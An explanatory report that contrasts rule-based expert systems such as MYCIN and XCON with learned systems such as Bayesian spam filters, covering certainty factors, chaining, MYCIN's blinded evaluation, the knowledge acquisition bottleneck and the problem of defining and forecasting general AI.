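# Expert systems and learned AI: how they differ, and why the date of general AI is disputed

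## What do "expert system", "machine learning" and "general AI" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as diagnosing an illness or translating a letter. Programmers have used two main methods. The first is to ask people who are good at a task how they do it and write their answers down as rules. A program that applies such rules is called an expert system. The second is machine learning, in which no one writes rules for the task, and a procedure instead adjusts numbers inside the program until its output fits a set of examples or the people judging the output approve of it. General AI (often "AGI", for artificial general intelligence) is a level of ability rather than a method, and means roughly that a machine matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. People disagree about whether either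 method can reach that level, and when.

### One task, done both ways

Spam filtering shows the difference well, because around the year 2000 people were doing it both ways and some of them measured the results. Suppose somebody reads through a pile of junk mail, notices what keeps coming up, and writes three rules:

1. IF the body contains "be over 21", THEN the message is spam.
2. IF the body contains ",000" and "!!" and "$", THEN the message is spam.
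3. IF the message begins "Dear Friend", THEN the message is spam.

These examples are realistic. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) gives the first as a typical keyword pattern and reports that the second was among the patterns that came with Microsoft Outlook 2000. The third is a habit of spammers that the programmer Paul Graham was tempted to filter on.

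The three rules make up the knowledge base, the part of an expert system that holds its rules and facts. A separate part, the inference engine, determines which rules apply to each incoming message and draws the conclusion. The split comes from the people who built MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that they wanted a program that could easily take in new knowledge. Because the two parts are separate, adding a fourth spam rule takes one more line in the knowledge base and no change to the inference engine.

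A program with only three rules barely deserves the name "expert system". Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, took the word "expert" to imply "both narrow specialization and competence", but they thought it more useful to ask how well a program does on a specific set of tasks than to decide exactly which programs the term covers. They did distinguish knowledge-based programs from ordinary ones. An ordinary payroll program contains plenty of knowledge about tax, but its programmers have built that knowledge into fixed steps that turn hours worked into a payslip. A knowledge-based payroll program would hold the tax rules explicitly, so an employee could also ask how much two more deductions would save.

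*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a switch from hand-written rules to a learned filter. Graham first spent about six months writing software to spot individual features of spam. This went well at first, and looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam while wrongly flagging only 1.2% of his other mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and as he made the filters stricter, they flagged more innocent messages. He gave up on writing features and started counting words instead.

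He took about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each word occurred in each pile. From the counts he computed, for every word, the probability that a message containing it is spam. Leaving aside some limits he put on rare and one-sided words, the formula is

p = s / (s + 2h)

where s is the word's count in the spam divided by the number of spam messages, and h is the same figure for the legitimate mail. (The 2 is a deliberate bias, because losing a real letter is worse than seeing an advertisement.) A word that turned up 200 times in 4,000 spams and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate messages would have s = 0.05 and h = 0.0025, so p comes out at about 0.91. When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

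P(spam) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₅)]

A message counts as spam if its spam probability is above 0.9. In Graham's mail, the word "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, and the formula gives a message containing both, with no other evidence, a probability of 99.97%. He was surprised to find that "ff0000", the code for bright red in a web page, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term, and that "describe" never occurred in his 4,000 spams. He had not written a rule for either, and probably never would have.

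Graham's spam filter illustrates most of the vocabulary of machine learning. The two piles of labelled mail are the training data, the examples from which a program gets its behaviour. Each word's probability is a parameter, an adjustable number set by training. The table of probabilities and the formula that combines them make up the model. People still made some choices by hand (the doubling, the fifteen words, the 0.9), but the probability for "ff0000" was calculated from the counts.

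The remaining term is generalisation, which means correct behaviour on cases that were not in the training data. A program that only memorised 8,000 messages would sort those messages perfectly but be useless on new ones. To test for generalisation, researchers hold some examples back from training. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, trained one of the first learned spam filters on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that had arrived later. Using words alone, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of what it flagged was junk. These figures are a little less impressive than they sound, because 88% of the messages in the collection were junk. In a further test, on a year of one user's mail of which only about a fifth was junk, the filter caught 80% of the junk, and 92.3% of what it flagged was junk. The filter did generalise, but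 less well on this more ordinary mail, even with the help of some hand-picked phrases and other clues.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues then compared hand-written and learned filters on 481 spam and 618 legitimate messages that one of them had received. Outlook's 58 keyword patterns caught 53% of the spam and a learned filter caught 84%. About 95% of what each filter flagged was spam. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the learned filter had trained on mail from the same inbox, whereas Outlook's patterns had to work for everyone. But being easy to adapt is an advantage of learned filters, since retraining one for each inbox takes some computing, while a person would have to rewrite the rules. Neither filter was good enough to delete mail unseen. When the researchers counted losing one legitimate message as 999 times worse than letting one spam message through, using no filter was better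 than using either.

### Neural networks and large language models

Graham's model is about as simple as a learned model gets, and anyone can read a parameter off the table and see what it means. Today's best-known systems instead use a neural network, a model made of many small calculating units arranged in layers, each of which passes numbers to the next. Its parameters include the strengths of the connections between units, called "weights". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in image recognition, the early layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and the deeper ones to combinations of these, such as faces, although nobody programmed a description of a face. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers.

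A large language model is a very large neural network first trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Its developers then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT is a program built on such a model. A later section explains how training sets the network's billions of connection strengths, which nobody can work out by counting words.

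### Written or learned, narrow or general

These terms involve two separate distinctions. Systems can differ in where their behaviour comes from, depending on whether people wrote down their knowledge or they acquired it through training. They can also be narrow or general, depending on how many kinds of task they can do. People probably confuse the two distinctions because the famous written systems were narrow and the famous recent learned ones are broad.

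But a learned system can be as narrow as an expert system. Whatever text Graham's filter is given, it can only return the probability that the text is spam. More data and more parameters don't automatically make a system less narrow. Self-driving cars rely heavily on learned models and are far more complicated than any mail filter, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes them as narrow systems.

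A system written by hand can also aim to be general. Bobrow and colleagues described a "high road" of expert-system research, which ultimately aimed for a program that could apply general principles and common sense across many fields. In 1986 such programs were too slow for large real-world problems, and only researchers used them. MYCIN and most working expert systems each handled a single task.

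"General-purpose AI" and "general AI" sound alike but refer to different breadths of ability. "General-purpose AI" means a system that can do a wide range of tasks, such as summarising a text, writing code and making a picture. Several systems already met that description when *International AI Safety Report* (2025) appeared, and chatbots built on large language models were the standard example. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives a common definition of general AI as a possible future system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, and calls general-purpose AI "a much weaker concept".

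There is no generally agreed definition of general AI. This report uses a deliberately loose one: AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, complained that the lack of a concrete definition hides how far existing AI is from human-level thinking. They proposed defining it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split this into ten equally weighted abilities, so a system that is brilliant at only a few cannot score well overall. A broader definition covers "all or almost all cognitive tasks". No well-educated adult can do the work of a surgeon, a patent lawyer and a composer, so a machine could meet the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues and still fail the broader one. Two people could therefore agree entirely about the future of the technology and give different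 dates for general AI because they define it differently.

### How to read a forecast

Forecasts of general AI usually attach a probability to a year, such as "a 50% chance by 2045". (The figures in this paragraph are invented.) Someone who gives that forecast thinks general AI is as likely as not to have arrived by the end of 2045, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in that year. The same person might put the chance at 10% by 2030 and 90% by 2110. A 10% chance of something enormous within a few years may be worth preparing for, even if the 50% year is decades away. A person who thinks general AI will probably never arrive has no 50% year.

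"Median" has two uses here. One forecaster's median is their own 50% year. A survey's median forecast is usually the middle answer when everyone's 50% years are put in order. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2150, the median is 2045, while the average is 2066 because one late answer raises it. If the last person had answered 3000 instead, the median would still be 2045, which is why researchers like to use it in surveys. For the same reason, a median can look like a consensus when there isn't one, as in this example, where the answers differ by more than a century.

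If an event doesn't happen by the stated year, that doesn't make a 50% forecast wrong, since the forecaster gave that outcome an even chance. We can check a spam filter's probabilities over many messages, since about nine in ten of those rated at 90% should turn out to be spam. Graham preferred probabilities to spam "scores" because, he argued, a probability may be mistaken but there is little doubt about what it means, whereas nobody knows what a score of 12 means. Sahami and colleagues did not believe that their own filter's probabilities were very accurate, even though it sorted mail well. Forecasts of general AI are harder to check because it arrives once or not at all. The best anyone can do is look at how forecasters have done on other questions, and at old forecasts whose dates have passed.

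### A short chronology

The history of AI divides into rough periods, named after whatever was getting the most attention, but they overlap a good deal. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) listed topics that ten people might study in two months, and the list included both approaches. One topic was the idea that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules, and another was how a set of artificial neurons could form concepts. McCarthy and his colleagues expected a significant advance on at least one of their problems in a single summer.

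- 1956: The Dartmouth workshop takes place in New Hampshire; most accounts treat it as the founding of AI as a field.
- 1970s and 1980s: Expert systems flourish, first in laboratories (MYCIN at Stanford) and then in companies such as Digital Equipment Corporation, which used one to configure customers' computer orders.
- 1990s: Statistical methods, which estimate probabilities from data, gain ground; the 1998 junk-mail filter is a typical product.
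- From 2012: Deep learning takes over much of the field after a neural network wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- From about 2020: Large language models become the centre of attention, with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022.

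## How does an expert system reach a conclusion?

A junk-mail rule classifies a message in one step. Most problems people bring to an expert take several steps, with one conclusion serving as evidence for the next, and some of the evidence is usually doubtful. MYCIN, a Stanford program, had to handle both difficulties when it recommended drugs for blood infections and meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, often before a laboratory had identified the organism responsible. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected nearly ten years of experiments on MYCIN and related programs in *Rule-Based Expert Systems* and admitted that progress had been slow and not always forward.

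### From DENDRAL's rules to MYCIN's

MYCIN's forerunner was another Stanford program, DENDRAL. *Expert Systems – A Natural History* (Shadbolt, 1989) describes its task as working out the molecular structure of an unknown compound from laboratory data, including its mass spectrum (a record of the fragments into which a molecule breaks). DENDRAL's programmers at first wrote chemical facts straight into the code. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, gives the example of a function called WEIGHT that returned 12 for carbon. The programmers had to rewrite the function for every new element or isotope. Once they had moved such facts into a table, adding one was trivial, and they learned from this to keep knowledge separate from the code that uses it. Getting knowledge into the program was already a bottleneck, and it remained a problem after DENDRAL.

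MYCIN's rules could not all be yes-or-no, as DENDRAL's were, because the physicians who supplied them kept using words like "suggests". Here is Rule 37, in slightly plainer English than the program printed.

IF
1. the organism is Gram-negative (a standard dye test sorts most bacteria into Gram-positive and Gram-negative), and
2. it is shaped like a rod, and
3. it can grow with or without oxygen, and
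4. the patient did not catch the infection in hospital,

THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, the number MYCIN used to represent how strongly evidence supports or opposes a conclusion. In the 1974 version, a person typed each rule in something close to English and rated its certainty from 1 to 10. MYCIN then printed the rule back in its own standard wording for approval. The program eventually had about 500 rules.

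### Backward and forward chaining

MYCIN uses backward chaining, which means its inference engine works back from a possible conclusion to the facts that would establish it. Suppose the goal is to identify an organism grown from a patient's blood. The engine finds the rules whose THEN part concludes something about the organism's identity and checks the IF part of each in turn. If a condition is not yet settled, settling it becomes a new goal, with its own list of rules to try. When no rule can settle a condition, the program prompts the user for the answer.

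Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give part of a sample consultation, which runs roughly like this:

1. The goal is the identity of the organism. Rule 9 would point to *Neisseria*, but it requires a round organism and this one is a rod, so the rule fails.
2. Rule 3 can also suggest an identity, but it needs to know which broad category the organism belongs to. The category becomes the new goal.
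3. Rule 37 can supply the category. Three of its four conditions already hold. The user gave the Gram stain in answer to question 11, for instance, and another rule worked out how the organism responds to oxygen.
4. No rule can say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, so the program puts this to the user as question 15.

If the user answers "no", Rule 37 supplies the category, and Rule 3 then uses the category to suggest an identity.

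Forward chaining runs the other way. The engine starts from the facts and fires every rule whose conditions they meet. Each conclusion joins the facts, which may allow more rules to fire, and the engine stops when there is nothing new to add. Imagine an order for a computer with a disk drive, to go in a cabinet that has no free slots, and three invented rules:

- IF the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, THEN add a controller.
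- IF the order has a controller and the cabinet has no free slot for it, THEN add a second cabinet.
- IF the order has two cabinets, THEN add a cable to connect them.

Only the first rule matches the order as it arrives. Adding the controller makes the second rule match, and adding the cabinet makes the third match. The third rule then adds a cable, although nobody had asked whether the order needed one. XCON, Digital Equipment Corporation's program for configuring orders, reasoned forward in this way.

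Backward chaining suits a consultation because the doctor has to type in each missing fact, and the program prompts only for facts that bear on its current goal. Forward chaining makes more sense when all the facts are available at the start and the task is to build something that fits them.

### An invented case with certainty factors

A certainty factor runs from −1 to 1. Positive numbers support a conclusion, negative numbers oppose it, and 0 means that the evidence has no bearing on it. The case below is invented, including the medicine. A patient has a blood infection, and two rules bear on whether a gut bacterium is causing it:

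- Rule A: IF the organism is rod-shaped AND the infection started in the gut, THEN it is a gut bacterium (0.7).
- Rule B: IF the patient has recently had abdominal surgery, THEN it is a gut bacterium (0.4).

The slide is a little smudged, so the doctor enters "rod-shaped" with a certainty of 0.9. She thinks the infection started in the gut, and gives that 0.8. The surgery is certain. The calculation then goes as follows:

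1. Rule A needs both its conditions, so the weaker one counts: the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.8.
2. Multiplying by the strength of the rule gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
3. Rule B has a certain premise, so it gives 1 × 0.4 = 0.4.
4. Together they give 0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736.

In the last step, Rule B closes 40% of the gap between 0.56 and complete certainty. Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same answer. More supporting rules would move the total closer to 1 but never past it. Even weak rules can add up quickly, as ten rules worth only 0.2 each give a total of 0.89.

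Many of MYCIN's rules also had a cut-off, treating a condition as true only if its certainty was above 0.2. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, explains that the cut-off saved effort, because without it the program would have asked the doctor extra questions to follow up very weak leads.

The cut-off caused trouble when evidence conflicted. MYCIN originally added up the evidence for a conclusion, added up the evidence against it, and subtracted. Eight or nine good rules might bring the support to 0.999, and then a single opposing rule of 0.8 would drag the total down to 0.199, just under the cut-off. In about 1977 the team adopted a new formula by William van Melle for combining a positive number x with a negative number y:

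(x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|)

This formula gives about 0.99 for the same conflict. In the invented case, an opposing rule of −0.4 would exactly cancel Rule B, reducing 0.736 to 0.336 / 0.6 = 0.56.

MYCIN ranked the candidate organisms by their numbers, cut the list at the largest gap, and chose treatment for all the organisms above the gap.

### Certainty factors are not probabilities

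The 0.736 does not mean that there is a 73.6% chance of a gut bacterium. A certainty factor measures how far the evidence moves belief, whatever the starting point was. For supporting evidence, the designers' definition amounts to

certainty factor = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

In a 1976 critique, *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams gave an example of how this can mislead. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 80% to 90%, and of another from 20% to 80%. The first has a certainty factor of 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 and the second 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A program that uses certainty factors to rank them will put the less probable hypothesis first.

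The designers accepted this but replied that the two measures nearly agree when a hypothesis starts out improbable, as any one organism does among many candidates. That is a fair answer for organisms, but MYCIN used the same arithmetic for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must start with a probability of at least 50%.

Some of the numbers also combined the strength of the evidence with the harm a mistake could cause. Several organisms can infect a burned patient, but MYCIN's rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The numbers were hard to choose. When the physician Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules in 1976, he worked in steps of 0.05, and his colleague William Clancey objected that nobody had a firm sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.1. Another colleague, Jan Aikins, passed on a Stanford professor's warning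 that specialists on the East Coast would probably disagree with Stanford's numbers.

Adams's more serious objection was that the combination formula assumes independent evidence. In the invented case, the doctor may suspect the gut because the patient has had abdominal surgery. Rule A and Rule B then count the surgery twice, so 0.736 is too high.

Adams showed that most of MYCIN's scheme, which its designers had offered as an alternative to probability theory, follows from probability theory if the pieces of evidence are independent. Independence also limits which certainty factors an expert can consistently choose. Suppose one patient in eleven has a disease, and a first finding has a certainty factor of 0.7. That finding raises the probability eightfold, from 1/11 to 8/11. A second finding that is independent of the first, both among patients in general and among those with the disease,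 multiplies the probability again, but by at most 11/8, since the result can't exceed 100%. Its certainty factor therefore can't be more than about 0.04. An expert who gave it 0.4 would contradict the independence assumption, probably without noticing.

The designers defended their method mostly on practical grounds. A full probabilistic treatment would have needed data that did not exist, or at least two estimates from the expert for every rule instead of one. Edward Shortliffe had listed several of the same faults and five alternative models in an internal memo in January 1976, but the team adopted none of the alternatives, largely because MYCIN was already making good decisions. Adams agreed that MYCIN worked, and thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. He warned that the method could not do as well in many other fields.

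Clancey and Gregory Cooper tested part of this defence in 1979. They rounded the certainty factors in all of MYCIN's rules to coarser and coarser scales and ran the program on ten meningitis cases. With steps of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases, but the recommended treatment changed in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. So the exact numbers mattered little for treatment. One reason is that a single drug often works against many organisms, an advantage that a program would lose if it had to name the one correct diagnosis. The experiment also didn't change the formula for combining certainty factors, so it is weak evidence about what happens when the evidence in a case isn't independent.

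Certainty factors came into wide use despite this. *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article, calls them the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems. Shortliffe himself later came to recommend an alternative, belief networks, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, written with Heckerman. Belief networks record which facts depend on which and then apply ordinary probability theory.

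### Asking "why?" and "how?"

When MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital (question 15), the user could type WHY instead of answering. The program then explained that the answer would help determine the organism's category, listed the three conditions it had already established, and printed the rest of Rule 37. If the user typed WHY again, MYCIN explained that it needed the category to find the organism's identity with Rule 3.

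The HOW command traced the reasoning in the other direction, showing how MYCIN had established any condition the user picked from the list. For the organism's response to oxygen, the program cited Rule 27 and its certainty factor of 0.8. For the Gram stain, it cited the user's answer to question 11.

MYCIN could explain its reasoning without a separate theory of explanation. During a consultation it kept a tree that recorded every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal and whether they had succeeded. It answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. The programmers had built all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could print a new rule in readable form without anyone writing a description of it.

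A strength of these explanations was that they showed the rules that had actually produced the advice. But a rule contains only what its author wrote into it. Rule 37 leaves out the medical reason why it matters where the patient caught the infection, and a doctor who kept typing WHY would move further up the chain of goals without ever reaching that reason.

### MYCIN against the Stanford physicians

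An early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections gave encouraging results, but the judges knew which advice came from the computer, and they disagreed with each other about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded study, which they published in 1979 and describe in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people prescribed for each case from a written summary: five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student. The eight people could consult any books and take as long as they wanted. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

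Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer. Each prescriber therefore received 80 ratings. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
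|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases is a small sample. Yu and his colleagues claimed only that it compared favourably with the specialists, which the study supports. Nobody, including MYCIN, scored above 65%. The cases were hard, and the experts often disagreed. In the three cases where most of the judges did not approve of MYCIN's treatment, it had prescribed penicillin alone and many of them wanted two drugs.

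Like MYCIN, the hospital's doctors never missed a treatable organism, but they achieved this partly by prescribing more drugs than MYCIN did. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

The study tested only how well MYCIN chose drugs, which is a narrower skill than caring for a patient. Someone had already examined the patients, ordered the tests and written up the relevant findings.

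Despite this result, MYCIN never went into routine use on hospital wards. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) wrote that it was running in a research setting and needed further evaluation before routine clinical use. Three years later, Yu and colleagues still listed four open questions: whether practising doctors would accept it, whether it would improve patients' care, what it would cost, and how the law would treat it. The blinded study could not answer these questions because it was done entirely on paper.

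Acceptance was in doubt for understandable reasons. The doctor had to type in the patient's details, and in the consultation described above, MYCIN had still not determined the organism's broad category by question 15. A busy doctor might reasonably have preferred to telephone a colleague. The program also covered only a few kinds of infection, so somebody first had to decide that the patient's illness was one of them.

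### EMYCIN: the engine without the medicine

Very little in MYCIN's inference engine was specific to infections. Van Melle and his colleagues removed the medical knowledge and called what was left EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN". It kept the language for writing rules, the backward chaining, the certainty factors and the explanations. People could then build an expert system for another field by writing new rules for the same engine.

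EMYCIN also helped people write rules by checking each new one for misspelled terms and impossible values, though it could not check whether the rule was sound medicine or engineering. It compared the new rule with existing rules that drew conclusions about the same thing. If two rules had identical conditions but contradictory conclusions, or if one rule only repeated another with extra conditions, the program reported the problem and left the expert to resolve it.

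Programmers call an engine of this kind a "shell". Another group made one by removing the geological knowledge from PROSPECTOR, a program that assessed the chances of finding mineral deposits, and companies were soon selling shells that ran on ordinary personal computers. Shells worked best on modest problems. Shadbolt quotes the AI researcher Alan Bundy, who told a British conference in 1987 that a typical success was a program with fewer than 100 rules for finding faults in one specialised piece of hardware. Bundy had not expected such a simple mechanism to solve so many commercially interesting problems.

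## Why did expert systems not grow into general AI?

XCON was the best evidence that expert systems could do more than find faults in one piece of hardware. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX computers in parts, and a typical machine had about 90, from a catalogue of some 4,000. Some orders combined incompatible parts, and others left out necessary ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which caused delays. Bobrow and colleagues recount that three attempts to write an ordinary program for the job had failed before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University tried rules. His program, XCON, had about 750 rules when Digital tested it in 1980 and about 3,500 by 1986.

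The figures people usually quote for XCON are 80,000 orders processed by 1986, accuracy of 95–98%, and savings of $25 million a year. All three appear in a Middlesex University lecture page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* (R1 was McDermott's name for the program), and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* also gives the $25 million. Neither explains how the $25 million was calculated. It was probably Digital's own estimate. Members of Digital's expert-system team also wrote a long retrospective, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*. The company had a reason to make XCON look good, because it wanted to sell to the AI market.

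Bobrow and his colleagues worked at Xerox and had less reason to praise XCON, but they also called it a real success. They reported that it configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders, and that customers paid only once their machines were working, so a forgotten part delayed payment. They put development at more than 50 person-years. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, that comes to about $5 million. XCON would then have been a good investment even if it saved only a fraction of the amount claimed.

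### The argument for adding more knowledge

Results like these made a much bigger idea look reasonable. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped to build DENDRAL, concluded from it that experts perform well mainly because of what they know, and that clever general methods of reasoning matter much less. Douglas Lenat, another AI researcher, thought the same was true of common sense. The two of them made the case together in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). In outline, it goes like this:

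1. Expert performance comes mostly from knowledge of the field, and a fairly simple inference engine can apply it.
2. People can state that knowledge, so programmers can write it down.
3. A program with enough stated knowledge, including the things everybody knows, will have common sense and can then learn the rest for itself.

If all three are true, general AI is mainly a very large job of data entry.

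### Is expertise mostly knowledge?

The early expert systems are good evidence that, at least in some fields, a program's performance depends more on its knowledge than on its reasoning method. MYCIN's engine did little more than chain rules together, yet with a few hundred rules it prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists. XCON's engine had even less to do, because the rules usually determined the right next step, and the program seldom had to undo an arrangement and try another.

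Chess is an exception, because a machine can replace much of an expert's knowledge of the game with search. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, attributed the win to number-crunching search on special hardware, which revealed little about how people play. Search works in chess because a program can play out millions of continuations and check how each one ends, which it can't do with treatments for a sick patient.

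I find, in any case, that the evidence does not stretch as far as the argument needs.

The evidence for expert systems came from single fields. MYCIN's knowledge of infections made it good at diagnosing infections, but that does not show that general intelligence consists of knowledge of many such fields.

### Can experts say what they know?

The builders of DENDRAL and MYCIN found that getting knowledge out of experts and into rules was slow and expensive, a difficulty that AI researchers call the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the hardest part came first, when the expert and the programmer had to agree on the basic concepts of the field. The programmer knew too little to ask good questions, and the words in which experts explain things to a beginner are often too loose for a program. Once they had a framework, the rules came fairly quickly. Then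 a long cycle began:

1. The expert proposes a new rule or a change to an old one.
2. The programmer enters it and reruns old cases to check that they still come out right.
3. If an old case goes wrong, the two of them discuss it and start again.
4. If the old cases are fine, the expert tries new ones until something fails, and they go back to the beginning.

The MYCIN team considered the time this took one of the key problems in building an expert system. They had also assumed that the rules would be independent enough for an expert to add one without looking at the others. In practice, some experts needed to see similar rules first, mostly to choose a sensible certainty factor. Some also had to learn how the engine would use a rule before they could write it properly. The team built a program, TEIRESIAS, to help experts correct the rules themselves, but the infectious-disease specialists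 never routinely used all of it.

In some fields no single expert had all the knowledge. When Xerox built Pride, a program that helps engineers design the paper path inside a copier, Bobrow and his colleagues found that some engineers produced plausible designs but could not analyse them, while others mainly analysed other people's designs. They made Pride an assistant rather than an automatic designer because they expected that some of the knowledge would always be missing.

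Writing down expertise is slow, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi doubted that people could put some skills into words at all. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left. For a given lean, the curvature of the turn must vary inversely with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the turn must be four times as tight. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and learning it does not help anyone ride.

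Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, used similar ideas against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He and his brother Stuart turned to expert systems in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that beginners follow rules, whereas experts have seen so many cases that they recognise what to do. If a programmer presses experts for rules, they fall back on the ones they learned as beginners, and the resulting program is competent at best. In one of their examples, Air Force instructors taught trainee pilots to scan the instruments in a fixed order, but eye tracking showed that the instructors did not follow that order themselves.

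MYCIN's performance against the Stanford specialists is only limited evidence against the Dreyfus brothers' view, because someone else had already examined the patients and decided what to record, which takes the kind of skill the brothers had in mind. Polanyi's example is also weaker evidence against AI than it seems, because a physicist can state the rule that a cyclist can't, and a machine could apply it. Tacit skill is mainly an obstacle to building programs by interviewing experts, and a program that acquired the skill in some other way might avoid this obstacle.

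### XCON's rules kept changing

Rules also need maintenance after they are written. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account of his time at Digital, Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the engineers who took over XCON from Carnegie Mellon were not AI experts, and they needed about a year and a lot of help before they could manage it alone. Digital later set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people for this kind of work.

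Bobrow and his colleagues broke down the roughly 2,500 rules that Digital had added to the original program. Nearly half refined what XCON already did, about 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% extended XCON to tasks such as laying out cables. By 1987 the total number of rules had reached 6,200. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that about half of the rules changed every year, which works out at some 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, so Digital had started rewriting it in a new rule language, RIME.

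The difficulty grows faster than the number of rules because rules affect each other. There are about 280,000 possible pairs among 750 rules and about 19 million among 6,200. Most pairs don't interact, but somebody has to know which ones do. A man who helped transfer XCON to Digital recalls, in a reader's comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, that people lost track. McDermott would add a few rules after talking to an expert, the program would go into an endless loop, and the programmers would spend hours finding out why. They eventually added a counter that forced the rules to run in a set order, which defeated much of the purpose of using rules. This is one man's recollection, but it fits what Soloway and his colleagues found.

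The problem may be less severe for general AI than it was for XCON. Digital kept bringing out new products, whereas most common sense changes slowly, and some facts, such as that water runs downhill, never need updating. But rules get harder to keep consistent as their number grows, even if the facts stay the same, and a program with common sense would need far more than 6,200 rules.

### Brittleness, and the attempt to write down common sense

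Expert systems were also brittle, failing suddenly on cases just outside the ones their builders had in mind. John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, gave an example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would probably have died of dehydration. MYCIN had no rule about keeping the patient alive until the drug worked, and it couldn't infer the need to do so because it had no model of how a disease affects the body.

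Lenat thought expert systems lacked the general knowledge that people fall back on when they meet a problem outside their specialty. In 1984 he started a project called Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to supply that knowledge. His staff wrote down things that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, using a formal language so that an inference engine could use them.

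One of Lenat's examples was a pair of sentences: Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon. A program needs something like the following statements to reach the same conclusion:

- A person saddened by an event has heard about it.
- Nobody hears about an event before it happens.
- Only living people are sad.

Each statement is easy to write, but there are a vast number of them and most have exceptions. For instance, someone can be saddened by an event they only expect. Some statements contradict each other, so the team divided the knowledge base into separate contexts. This allowed vampires to exist in a context for horror stories but not in the one for biology.

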